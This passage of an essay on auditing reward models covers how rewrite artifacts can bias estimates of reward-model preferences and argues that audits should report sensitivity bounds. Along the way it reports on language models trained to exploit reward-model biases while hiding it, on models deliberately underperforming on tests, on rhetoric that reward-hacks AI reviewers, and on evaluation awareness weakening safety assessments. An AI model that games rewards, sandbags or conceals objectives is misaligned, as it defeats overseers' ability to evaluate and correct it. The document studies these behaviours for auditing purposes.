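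Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable and let the instruction define the attribute. They contrast asking for a "more helpful" response with also asking for "additional relevant information or clarification", and say that changing the instruction generally changes the attribute. Defining the attribute this way may be precise enough. VanderWeele (2018) proposes in an appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework* that an intervention is well defined if each individual has a unique outcome, or a unique distribution of outcomes, under it. A fixed instruction to a fixed version of GPT-4o gives each response such a distribution of scores.

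However, if helpfulness is defined as whatever GPT-4o does when told to be helpful, then corrected spelling is part of helpfulness, so bias is impossible and there are no artifacts to bound. The auditor therefore also has to list the changes that don't count, such as spelling and formatting. The conclusion also applies only to GPT-4o's edits under one instruction.

An auditor who wants a broader conclusion can try several instructions and report all the results. Each estimate is the effect of one version plus its own bias, $\hat\tau_k = \tau_k + b_k$, so the spread between estimates reflects both real differences in effect and differences in bias. The estimates can still support a claim about direction. If three instructions give estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, all three true effects are positive as long as no bias reaches 0.2 (ignoring sampling error). The auditor can report 0.2 as the tipping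 point for the claim that all three versions raise the reward, though an untested fourth might lower it. Auditors can also limit their claims to edits that a script makes by a fixed rule, which leaves only one version.

The objection barely weakens claims about surface features, such as triple spaces or a particular closing phrase, because there are few ways to add them. Length and sentiment need more care, but an auditor can bound their effects after specifying what may change with them and leaving out responses to which they don't apply. The objection is right that no single number can describe the effect of helpfulness, and probably of complexity, because these attributes consist of the changes that an auditor would otherwise hold fixed. For these attributes, the auditor can bound the effect of a particular kind of edit, such as adding a worked example, and should name that edit in the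 finding.

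## How large leftover artifacts are in practice

If an auditor reports that a leftover bias of 0.50 reward points would cancel a finding, readers still have to judge whether a bias that large is likely. Researchers who study people usually compare the hidden variable with variables they measured, and statisticians disagree about how well this works. Auditors of reward models can also count an artifact in the texts and measure how much it changes the score. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 contain such measurements, or figures from which readers can calculate them.

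### Comparing the unknown with the known

Economists often use a ratio called Oster's delta, after the economist Emily Oster. In the notation of the earlier regression, where $D$ is the treatment, $X\beta$ is what the measured variables contribute to the outcome and $\gamma Z$ is what the hidden ones contribute, it is

$$\delta_{\text{Oster}} = \frac{\text{cov}(D, \gamma Z)/\text{var}(\gamma Z)}{\text{cov}(D, X\beta)/\text{var}(X\beta)}$$

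A value of 1 means roughly that the hidden variables are as closely tied to the treatment as the measured ones. Researchers calculate the value that would reduce their estimate to zero, and they usually call the result robust if that value is above 1.

*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2023) shows that judging robustness by the delta needed to make an effect exactly zero can be badly misleading. The paper re-examines a study of how social capital contributed to the rise of the Nazi party. Delta would have to reach −32 to make the effect exactly zero, which makes the result look very robust. But the data are already consistent with an effect of the opposite sign at a delta of only 0.586.

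This is possible because the corrected effect can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero as delta changes. The corrected effect is a solution to a cubic equation, which can have up to three solutions, and some of these become extremely large near a delta of 1. Masten and Poirier prove that, unless researchers also limit how large the bias can be, the delta needed to reverse a sign is never above 1, so no result is robust to a change of sign by the usual standard.

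An auditor who states the bias directly in reward points avoids this problem. If the bias is at most $M$ points, the true effect lies between $\hat\tau - M$ and $\hat\tau + M$. This range widens steadily as $M$ grows, so it reaches zero before it includes any effect of the opposite sign.

Choosing $M$ is difficult. For this reason, Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, call a direct limit on the bias "naive." They explain that most methods avoid this difficulty by using ratios of hidden to measured variables. They list eleven such ratios, which can lead to different conclusions about the same study, and the data can't show which one to trust.

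They propose a test for the ratios. If a researcher observes a random half of all the variables that matter, the hidden half is as important as the measured half, apart from chance, so a sensible ratio should approach 1 as the number of variables grows. The most widely used ratio, a version of Oster's delta, fails this test, but several alternatives pass.

*Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026) presents a ratio that passes. It divides the spread in the treatment that the hidden variables predict by the spread that the measured variables predict, and it allows the two groups of variables to be correlated. The choice of ratio can change a study's conclusions. An earlier study of how life on the American frontier shaped modern beliefs used Oster's method to argue that hidden variables didn't matter. With the new ratio, the study's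 questionnaire results were often fragile, while its results on elections and property taxes held up.

A ratio that passes the test can still be hard to interpret. Diegert and colleagues point out that if the measured variables strongly predict the treatment, even a small ratio can mean that the hidden ones matter a lot. In a rewriting audit, for example, headings alone might be nearly enough to tell which answers GPT-4o had lengthened. An uncounted artifact only a third as strong could still cause a serious bias.

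Auditors also measure what is easy to count, rather than a random half. They count headings, typos and words, and leave out tone and emphasis. If tone and emphasis affect reward scores more, a comparison with the features auditors count will be too reassuring.

### Counting an artifact and finding its price

An auditor has the full text of both versions of every answer, whereas an epidemiologist can't count a trait that nobody recorded, or give it to people to see what happens. The auditor can use a script to count how many answers in each group have headings. To measure how much headings add to the score, another script can delete them from a batch of answers and the reward model can score the results. Multiplying this effect by the difference in how common headings are between the groups gives the bias. The auditor therefore no longer has to guess $M$ for any artifact that a script can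 find and remove.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured on a large scale how much of the gain in reward came without a gain in quality. They trained language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against small reward models of similar size, and used two larger Skywork reward models as the standard of quality. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in the small reward models' scores was not matched by a rise in the larger models' scores.

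To find out what the unearned reward was for, they wrote eight fixed rules, each of which deletes one feature and leaves the remaining words exactly as they were. They checked samples of the edited texts by hand, tightened several rules, and then ran checks on the full set of 46,500 outputs:

| Feature deleted | Outputs changed | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 66.6% | no content removed |
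| Concluding summary | 23.5% | no answer lost in 10,907 edits |
| Repeated sentences | 7.4% | nothing deleted by mistake |
| Lists of resources | 5.8% | nothing deleted by mistake |
| Disclaimers | 4.7% | 87% of deleted sentences were disclaimers |
| Template phrases | 2.8% | none of 10 wrong |
| Repeating the user's request | 1.5% | 3 doubtful cases in 20 |
| Comments on the answer's own quality | 0.3% | nothing deleted by mistake |

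Few rewriting studies offer evidence this good that an edit worked as intended. Fixed rules still make mistakes, since 13% of the sentences deleted as disclaimers were something else. Deleting bullet points may also make a text read awkwardly, even though it removes no words.

Formatting's share of the unearned reward depended heavily on the reward model. It was 35% when a Qwen language model trained against a Qwen reward model, 8% when a Llama language model trained against the same reward model, and at most 4% with a Llama reward model. The share also changed during training, and in the all-Qwen case it was −20% after 100 steps and 35% after 600. An auditor therefore can't rely on another paper's estimate of how much a heading changes the reward, and has to measure the effect on similar texts with the reward model being audited.

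The eight rules together explained 6% to 30% of the unearned reward. Length was associated with another 14% to 30%, although that figure overlaps with formatting. So the features that are easiest to count accounted for at most about half. This is direct evidence that an uncounted artifact may be stronger than the counted ones.

The larger Skywork models are not a neutral standard either. An earlier search found that a model from the same series favours extra spaces and made-up details. If the small and large models reward a feature equally, it doesn't count as unearned. The shares above measure how much more the small models reward a feature than the large ones do, and the full reward for that feature could be higher.

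### Prices in standard deviations

Wang, Du and colleagues put all their scores on one scale, where 1 is the standard deviation of scores across a reference set of ordinary answers. This makes it possible to compare several kinds of change:

| Change | Reward model | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the length | Qwen and Llama | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Inventing details instead of admitting uncertainty | Qwen | 0.46 to 0.73 |
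| Inventing details instead of admitting uncertainty | Llama | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Adopting a wrong answer that the user suggested | Qwen and Llama | −0.21 to 0.18 |

The figure for length comes from the researchers' slopes of 0.11 to 0.17 per unit of log length, assuming natural logarithms. All of these figures come from comparing answers that also differed in other ways, not from editing answers, so they could themselves include artifacts.

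The paper's other results give a rough estimate of the formatting effect in the all-Qwen case. The unearned reward was about 0.8 standard deviations, and 35% of that is roughly 0.3 standard deviations. This is an average over all answers, including those with no formatting to delete, so the effect is probably larger for answers that have formatting.

They also found that a reward model scores answers from its own model family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than other reward models do, relative to the larger models' scores. A single rewrite could introduce a similar difference if the original and the rewrite came from different model families, but a double rewrite should cancel it.

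The most worrying estimate is the one for invented details. A rewriter that lengthens an answer or makes it sound more confident may well add a specific name or number. If it does so in 20% more of the answers on one side, the Qwen estimates imply a bias of about 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, as much as the whole estimated effect of doubling the length. Invented details are also among the harder artifacts to count, because no script can reliably tell them from true ones.

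### What win rates reveal

Bharadwaj and colleagues report win rates, not the size of the score differences. Reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. If the score differences are normally distributed, these win rates correspond to average differences of 1.25 and 0.26 times their standard deviation. By this measure, an artifact would have to be almost five times as strong to cancel the preference for structure as to cancel the preference for length.

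The two results can be combined to see how fragile the preference for length is. Suppose that reward models don't care about length at all, but that some of the lengthened answers also became lists. Lists win 89.5% of the time, and the other pairs would split evenly. The share $s$ of pairs in which only the longer answer is a list would have to satisfy

$$0.895\,s + 0.5\,(1-s) = 0.601$$

which gives $s \approx 0.26$. If GPT-4o turned about a quarter of the answers into lists when it lengthened them and turned them back when it shortened them, that alone could explain the result. The auditor could check this in minutes, since Bharadwaj and colleagues already use a simple script to detect lists in training data. Chance is a further concern. With 100 questions, sampling error could move a figure of 60% by nearly ten points in either direction. Averaging over four reward models may not help much,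 because they had the same training data.

The claim that reward models like length more than people do is much safer. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of the same pairs, about 26 points less often than reward models did. An artifact that people and reward models value equally would raise both percentages and leave this gap roughly unchanged. People and reward models seem to value lists equally or nearly so. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, taking the majority of human judges as people's choice, so reward models' overall preference for lists can't exceed people's by more than about 15 points. Even if every lengthened answer had become a list, that difference would probably explain at most about 15 of the 26 points.

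For structure itself, by contrast, the same comparison is weak evidence of a bias. The reward models almost certainly prefer lists, but people seem to like them nearly as much.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter one, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with people on 32.8% of the pairs on average, with individual models ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%. Nobody rewrote these answers, so they contain no rewrite artifacts. But the longer answers may have had other merits, and the researchers selected only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so the figures don't show how much reward models favor length in general.

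Liu, Miao and colleagues' method for correcting reward models covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It learns to recognise most of these partly from rewrites. To limit artifacts, they both lengthened and shortened answers, and for verbosity and emojis they subtracted the effect of a matched control rewrite. They also trained a separate component to absorb whatever changes all the rewrites had in common.

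Including that component improved the corrected models' accuracy by a further 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark and the version of the method. But with one of the five reward models, every result was better without it. Rewrites probably share side effects that show up in a reward model's internal states, but this experiment isn't evidence that they are very large.

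### Scores that rise in both directions

If a text's score rises when a rewriter makes it more formal, that is much weaker evidence that the scorer rewards formality if the score also rises when the rewriter makes the same text plainer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in language models that review scientific papers, in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* They had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 conference submissions along six dimensions, in both directions. Five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5, then scored the rewrites on a ten-point scale.

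Each average below covers all 120 papers, both rewriters, all five reviewers and two sets of reviewing instructions. If an edit and its opposite have equal and opposite true effects, half the sum of the two changes is the shift that any rewrite causes, and half the difference is the effect of the attribute:

| Dimension | More | Less | Shift common to both | Effect of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
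| Emphasis on evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | −0.01 | 0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.12 | 0.07 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | +0.09 | 0.05 |
| Complexity of language | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

For the prominence of contributions and for technical formality, the shift common to both rewrite directions is larger than the effect of direction. The clearest case is GPT-5 mini reviewing Opus 4.8's rewrites under strict instructions. More formal language raised its scores by 0.367 points, and plainer language raised them by 0.358. A study that tested only the more formal version would have attributed the increase to formality, when almost all of it came from rewriting itself.

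The common shift has other possible explanations. Formal and plain language could each improve a paper in different ways, and reviewers may lower scores for modest claims more than they raise them for bold ones. Some of the paper's more striking figures also come from very small groups. Many edits raised scores by 0.67 points in both directions among the submissions that people had rated highest, but that group contains fewer than five papers.

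Comparing the two rewrites with each other removes the shift they share, as a double rewrite does, but the result still depends on the rewriter. Under the standard instructions, emphasising the evidence raised scores by 0.08 points when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and by 0.32 when Opus 4.8 did. The difference between the rewriters is about as large as the average effect. Some of it may be due to artifacts, and some to Opus 4.8 following the instruction more thoroughly.

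In the same study, the six "more" edits raised scores by a total of 0.96 points when the rewriters made each one separately, but by only 0.20 when Li and colleagues asked for all six at once. A rewriter with six goals may pursue each less vigorously, but the effects probably also overlap. If artifacts in reward models behave similarly, adding up their separate biases will often overstate the total.

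### How well people detect off-target changes

Auditors have to rely on readers to count artifacts that a script can't. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, using 282 rewritten scientific claims. Four of the paper's authors judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning, and accepted 81.8%. The rate was lowest (74.5%) when the rewriter had tried to impress reviewers and highest (90.0%) when it had only inserted one decorative word, so even a one-word edit seemed to change the meaning about a tenth of the time.

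The judges often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning. Their agreement was only 0.25 on Cohen's kappa or a similar measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A kappa of 0.25 sounds worse than it is. When about 82% of labels are "consistent", two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree about 70% of the time, which leaves little room to improve on chance. The kappa implies that the judges agreed on nearly 80% of claims. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.71.

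An auditor can tolerate some of this disagreement, because the bias depends on how often an artifact appears in each group rather than on which texts have it. If readers make the same mistakes in both groups, many of them cancel. But readers who know that one set of answers is supposed to be friendlier may read it differently, so they shouldn't know which instruction produced each text.

The uncertainty also depends on the number of texts. With 141 texts in each group and a rate of about 82%, the gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. For an artifact of 0.3 standard deviations, this adds an uncertainty of less than 0.03 standard deviations, which is good enough for most purposes. For an artifact of 2 reward points, like the typos in the misspelled film review, it adds 0.18 points. Reducing the margin of error to 2 percentage points would take about 2,900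 texts per group.

Wu and colleagues also measured how the rewrites affected 11 models that check claims against a table or figure. These models don't give rewards, but the results suggest which changes in tone matter. A more cautious tone made every model more likely to accept claims that the evidence refuted, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Correcting the grammar changed that rate by less than 3 points in either direction. Part of the effect of the cautious tone is reasonable, since "roughly 30%" is harder to refute than "30%", and the rewriters often added such words before numbers.

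### Which findings have room to spare

Raw reward points aren't comparable across models. ArmoRM's scores for two versions of an answer often differ by a few hundredths of a point, while FsfairX scored the misspelled review two points higher after GPT-4o corrected it. Expressing differences in standard deviations helps, but the standard deviation depends on the texts, so the same change looks larger in a set of similar answers than in a varied one. It is safest to compare an effect with an artifact measured by the same reward model on the same texts.

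Findings from fixed-rule edits, such as a script that triples every space, are the most robust to leftover artifacts, because there is no rewriter to introduce other changes. The preference for structured answers is also hard to attribute to artifacts. In the reviewing results, artifacts seem unlikely to reverse the effect of emphasising evidence, but they may change its size.

Effects of length are small enough that a modest artifact could match them. In the small reward models, doubling an answer's length goes with a gain of only about 0.1 standard deviations. Formatting is worth roughly 0.3, so a rewriter that added formatting to an additional third of the longer answers would cause a bias as large as that gain. In the RATE paper's eight sampled ELI5 answers, the second rewrite removed an average of about 0.017 points from the estimated effect of length and left only 0.002. If that correction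 were off by about a tenth, the error would be as large as the remaining effect.

Small effects of tone, formality and sycophancy are similarly vulnerable to artifacts, which are harder to count in these cases. Claims about a single pair of answers are the least reliable. In *RewardExplainer*, only 38% to 48% of the reasons that trained models proposed for such a pair passed the test of adding and removing the behaviour, and 25% would pass if each of the two results were a coin toss. Many of the proposed reasons were presumably wrong, but an accidental change can also easily outweigh a real effect in a single pair. Averaging over many pairs removes accidental changes that vary between pairs, but not those that the rewriter makes consistently in one direction.

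## Whether alignment audits should have to report such bounds

Reward models seem to prefer both lists and long answers, but a much weaker artifact could explain the preference for length than the preference for lists. An audit that only names both as biases hides this difference. Medical researchers have argued for years about whether authors should have to report how much hidden bias would overturn their results, and what happened when some began reporting it supports both sides.

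### Where reward models come into an audit

In an alignment audit, auditors examine a trained language model for hidden objectives or other behaviour its developers would not want. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of three approaches, along with fixed tests and monitoring. Auditors may need a claim about a reward model to explain a habit the language model has picked up, as with ChatGPT's goblins, or to approve a reward signal before anyone trains on it.

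In the best-known exercise of this kind, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so, then asked teams of auditors to work out what was wrong with it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams in this exercise and its later replication had to uncover 52 biases, and that some failed even after tens of researcher-hours.

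The organisers could mark the teams' answers because they had planted the biases themselves, but in a real audit nobody has a list of the biases to check against. Kocher and colleagues look for leads by comparing the scores a language model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. On models with planted biases, a single pass turned up words related to about a third of them. If such words suggest that the model has learned to write closing summaries, the auditor still has to find out whether the reward model favours summaries or something that tends to come with them. If the auditor tests this with rewrites, an artifact could lead them to investigate the wrong property.

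### The case for a rule

The calculation takes almost no extra work, because an auditor who has an estimate and its standard error already has the tipping point. Bounds also make findings easier to compare. In the study of Skywork-V2-8B, adding bold type raised the score by 0.39 points and adding emojis lowered it by 2.20. If general polish had added 0.4 points to every rewrite's score, bold type itself would have almost no effect, while the effect of emojis would still be large (about −2.6).

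I think a careful reader can work out the tipping point without help, because it is just the confidence interval read in a different way. But the reader can't count the headings in the rewrites or measure how much a heading changes that reward model's score. Only the auditor can easily do that, so a useful rule would require auditors to report the tipping point beside the artifacts they have measured.

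Medicine offers some precedents, though most are weaker than a rule. Under STROBE, a widely used checklist for observational studies, authors describe any sensitivity analyses they did, but they don't have to do any. The 2025 TARGET guideline covers studies that use existing records to imitate a hypothetical randomised trial. According to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, its 21-item checklist encourages authors to state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions and to report sensitivity analyses that help assess those assumptions. PLOS Medicine has since gone further and asked that new studies of this type follow the guideline, as Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference*.

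Something like TARGET was clearly needed. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials*, a review of 200 such studies, found that reporting was inconsistent and often left out necessary information.

When VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value, they recommended that every observational study intended as evidence of causation report it or use another sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett designed the robustness value to fit in an ordinary results table for much the same reason. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) gives the strongest argument for making such reporting compulsory. It discusses a survey by Blum, Tan and Ioannidis of 87 articles that reported E-values. The E-values for the confidence intervals in those articles seem somewhat larger than those other researchers calculated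 for whole fields, whether or not the original studies had reported any. We would expect this if researchers published E-values only when they looked good. The comparison is only suggestive because it uses different sets of studies, but VanderWeele and Mathur expect selective reporting to be pervasive until journal editors require some form of sensitivity analysis.

An auditor has similar reasons to be selective. Showing that a finding is fragile weakens the report, and readers who don't expect the calculation won't notice its absence.

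### What authors did with the E-value

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis were sceptical of E-values and had published an article on their limitations and misinterpretations in 2019. They found examples in their survey. Only 34 of the 87 articles (39%) named a specific variable that might have biased the result. Another problem was that 33 articles reported an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval, so readers couldn't see whether a much weaker hidden variable would make the result statistically insignificant.

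The survey also recorded what authors concluded. Where they judged hidden confounding unlikely to affect the result, the median E-value for the interval was 1.49. Where they judged it likely, the median was 1.28. The difference is in the right direction, but it is small, and VanderWeele and Mathur note that nobody tested it formally. They find another figure more troubling. In at least a quarter of the studies whose authors were reassured, the interval's E-value was 1, meaning that the data were compatible with no effect even without any hidden bias. (Some of these authors may have been defending a finding of no effect. The usual E-value is no help there, because it measures how hard it would be to explain an effect away.)

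Individual papers show how badly this can go. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, which links cannabis to birth defects, reports that values above 1.25 are "generally considered to indicate causal effects". The formula for the E-value shows how low that bar is, since an E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of

$$RR = \frac{1.25^2}{2 \times 1.25 - 1} \approx 1.04$$

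By this standard, a 4% difference in risk would count as causal. The paper also gives 9 as the E-value for smoking and lung cancer and calls it a gold standard that many of its own results exceed. But 9 is about the risk ratio that Cornfield had to explain, and the E-value for that ratio is about 17.5. A related paper on birth defects in Europe, *Geospatiotemporal and Causal Inferential Study of European Epidemiological Patterns*, cites its high E-values as a reason to think its results meet the criteria for "quantitative formal causal inference".

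These two papers are probably extreme. A more ordinary case is *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults*, which calls two associations "somewhat robust" when the E-values for their intervals are 1.39 and 1.26. The wording is cautious, but 1.26 is almost the same as the 1.25 that the cannabis paper took as a sign of causation. A reader can't tell whether 1.26 is reassuring without knowing how strongly other traits are related to suffering and to depressed mood.

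So a compulsory number might make fragile findings look respectable. But when reporting is optional, many authors seem to ignore hidden bias. Blum and colleagues also sampled 69 papers without an E-value from the same journals, and 52 of them had no discussion of unmeasured confounding. This doesn't show that calculating an E-value makes authors more careful, since those who choose to calculate one may already care more about the problem.

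VanderWeele and Mathur respond with three reporting rules: giving the E-value for the interval as well as the estimate, discussing which variables might be missing, and comparing the E-value with associations for measured variables. The last two would have helped most with the papers above, and software can't produce either from the main result alone. For an auditor, following them means naming the likely artifacts and counting them.

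### Ways a rule could backfire

An auditor could comply with a badly written rule and still mislead readers by choosing a convenient comparison. The earlier hypothetical finding of 0.50 reward points loses significance at a bias of 0.40. If headings are worth 0.4 points, they could produce that bias only by appearing in every text with the attribute and in none without it, which sounds impossible. But if corrected spelling is worth 2.0 points, it could produce the same bias with a gap of only 20 percentage points between the two groups. A rule should therefore require auditors to report the tipping point in reward points, followed by comparisons with every artifact they measured.

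Reporting the bound in reward points leaves auditors less room for choice than reporting the robustness value, which depends on the design of the audit. But readers who don't know the reward scale also need the standard deviation of the scores.

A pass mark would make all of this worse, because auditors would aim for it. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against using TARGET to judge a study's quality or risk of bias, since the checklist is meant to help readers find the relevant information. Tipping points should be used in the same way. An auditor who reports a fragile preference for length, and describes it as fragile, has done the job properly.

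A harder objection is that bounds could take the place of better experiments. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 drug studies from 2022, 70% of which had at least one "design-related" bias, meaning one that the investigators introduced themselves. Rewrite artifacts are also design-related, because they come from the auditor's own procedure. It would be odd to calculate how much damage they could do when a better instruction to the rewriter might prevent them.

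VanderWeele and Mathur accept a version of this point. They think that if researchers know of three or four important variables they haven't measured, the data probably can't support a reasonable estimate, and that a sensitivity analysis helps most when researchers know of at most one. So if lengthened answers seem to contain more headings, more examples and a friendlier tone, an auditor should first measure these differences or change the rewrites to remove them, then use the bound for whatever remains.

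I don't think the calculation competes with experiments, since it takes only a minute and can even show which one to run next. If a finding would hold despite a bias of up to 0.40 points and the measured artifacts add up to 0.05, another control edit is unlikely to change the conclusion. But if the artifacts add up to 0.35, another control edit is the obvious next experiment.

Another worry is that any rule would be premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of the talk about third parties "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could verify or falsify. This seems right for loss of control, which is Cotra's subject, but a claim about a reward model is much narrower.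 An outsider with access to the model can rescore the same texts and use a script to count the same headings. Claims about reward models would therefore be an easy place to start for auditors who want to practise making standardised claims.

### What current rules and reviews ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed set of rules that bears on such audits. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is optional, since developers may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The relevant provisions are in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the institute hosts online. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that it would cover between 5 and 15 companies.

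An appendix on model evaluations requires these companies to ensure internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines internal validity as results that are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. Its examples of how to demonstrate this include large enough samples, measures of statistical power, "controlling for confounding variables", repeated runs under varied conditions, and reports of how much human annotators agree. Sensitivity bounds are not among the examples, so a company could offer one as evidence but is not required to. The provisions also apply to evaluations of the finished model, so they would cover a study of the reward model only if the company relied on that study in its assessment.

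Two other provisions come closer to the idea. Companies must justify their conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold", which is a tipping point expressed in words. They must also build in a safety margin that allows for the limitations of their own assessments. An auditor who knew how large an artifact would have to be to overturn a finding could put a figure on either the tipping point or the margin.

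Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for a series of claims, including that the models it covers are very unlikely to have unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment. Evidence about reward models would matter for one supporting claim, that the specific training processes used for those models probably didn't produce such misalignment. The section on limitations has headings such as "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". A sensitivity analysis would add how much more prevalent it would have to be to change the overall conclusion, but no heading in the table of contents mentions one.

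METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has pressed Anthropic on a closely related point. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined an earlier report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was about the "sensitivity" of the alignment assessment, meaning its ability to detect misbehaviour. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and suspected there were others like them.

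In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers one section of the August report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who have only a company's report can't count artifacts or rerun an experiment, so they would depend on the company to include any bounds.

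METR's complaint in March raises the question of what a clean result is worth if the test could have missed the problem. METR wasn't discussing reward models or requesting the kind of sensitivity bound described here, but the same question applies whenever an auditor reports that a reward model has no bias.

### When the auditor finds nothing

An audit can go wrong by reporting a bias that isn't there or by missing one that is. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on certain tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, so they must have been wrong about at least one of the underperforming models and at least two of the other three.

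Extra polish from a rewrite might look like a preference for the attribute, but an artifact that lowers the score can also hide a real preference. Suppose an auditor tells a rewriter to add flattery to an answer and keep the length about the same. The rewriter has to cut something to make room, and if it cuts a useful fact, the score falls. If the flattery raises the score by about as much as the missing fact lowers it, the auditor will see no effect. A failed rewrite can have the same result, as with the answer about anxiety treatments whose details GPT-4o couldn't restore.

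To put a bound on a null result, the auditor first has to choose the smallest effect that would matter, $m$. A bias can hide an effect of this size if it pushes the estimate down by at least

$$b_{\text{hide}} = m - (\hat\tau + 1.96\,\text{se})$$

where $\hat\tau$ is the estimate and se is its standard error. The term in brackets is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, so this is the distance between the largest effect the data allow and the smallest one the auditor cares about. (For an attribute that the reward model might penalise, the auditor does the same at the other end of the interval.)

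Suppose that an effect of 0.30 points would matter, and compare two invented audits of flattery that both find an effect of 0.03:

| | 2,500 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 95% interval | −0.07 to 0.13 | −0.46 to 0.52 |
| Bias that could hide an effect of 0.30 | 0.17 | none needed |

In the larger audit, an artifact would have to lower the estimate by 0.17 points to hide a worrying preference. If a lost fact costs 0.5 points, the share of versions in which the rewriter dropped a fact would have to be 34 percentage points higher for the flattering versions than for the plain ones. The auditor can check whether that is plausible by reading a sample of the rewrites. In the smaller audit, the interval includes effects well above 0.30 points, so the auditor couldn't rule out a worrying preference even with perfect rewrites, and a finding of "no bias"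 is very weak evidence that there is none.

Chernozhukov and colleagues' robustness value can also be calculated for a chosen value other than zero, so the statistics are not new. Choosing $m$ is the difficult part. An auditor who chooses it after seeing the results can always make it large enough for the null to look secure. The audit plan should therefore specify $m$ in advance, preferably as a comparison that readers can judge, such as the reward for doubling an answer's length.

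If the rule covered only positive findings, anyone who wanted a clean report could test each attribute on 100 responses, find nothing significant, and not have to explain further. Developers usually prefer clean reports, so I think the requirement matters at least as much for null results as for positive ones.

### A minimal report and its cost

A short table would hold most of what a reader needs. This one is for an invented finding that a reward model favours answers which begin by praising the user's question:

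| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimate | +0.50 points (95% interval 0.40 to 0.60), from double rewrites of 2,500 responses; scores have a standard deviation of 1.25 |
| Tipping point | A bias of 0.40 removes significance, and 0.50 removes the effect |
| Measured imbalance | Exclamation marks outside the praise: 22% against 9% of texts, worth 0.3 points each, bias 0.04. Headings: 12% against 10%, worth 0.4 points, bias 0.01 |
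| Control edit | Adding a neutral sentence of the same length: +0.06 points |
| Rewriters | Three models, with exact versions and instructions; separate estimates of 0.62, 0.51 and 0.37 |

The counted artifacts account for a bias of 0.05, so uncounted ones would have to add another 0.35, seven times as much, to make the result insignificant. In the study of small reward models, the easily counted features explained at most about half of the unearned reward. Uncounted artifacts may therefore well be as strong as the counted ones, but they are unlikely to be seven times as strong. The auditor shouldn't subtract both the 0.05 and the 0.06 from the estimate, because the neutral sentence may have added some of the same exclamation marks, which would then be counted twice. The lowest of the three rewriters' estimates, 0.37, better shows how much the size of the effect depends on who does the rewriting.

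For a null result, the second row would give $m$ and the bias that could hide it. For a vague attribute such as helpfulness, the first row would have to specify the particular edit.

I would add five randomly chosen pairs of texts. The EU code already requires companies to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reber and colleagues printed randomly sampled rewrites in their appendix, where readers can see that some of the helpfulness rewrites failed, which the averages don't reveal.

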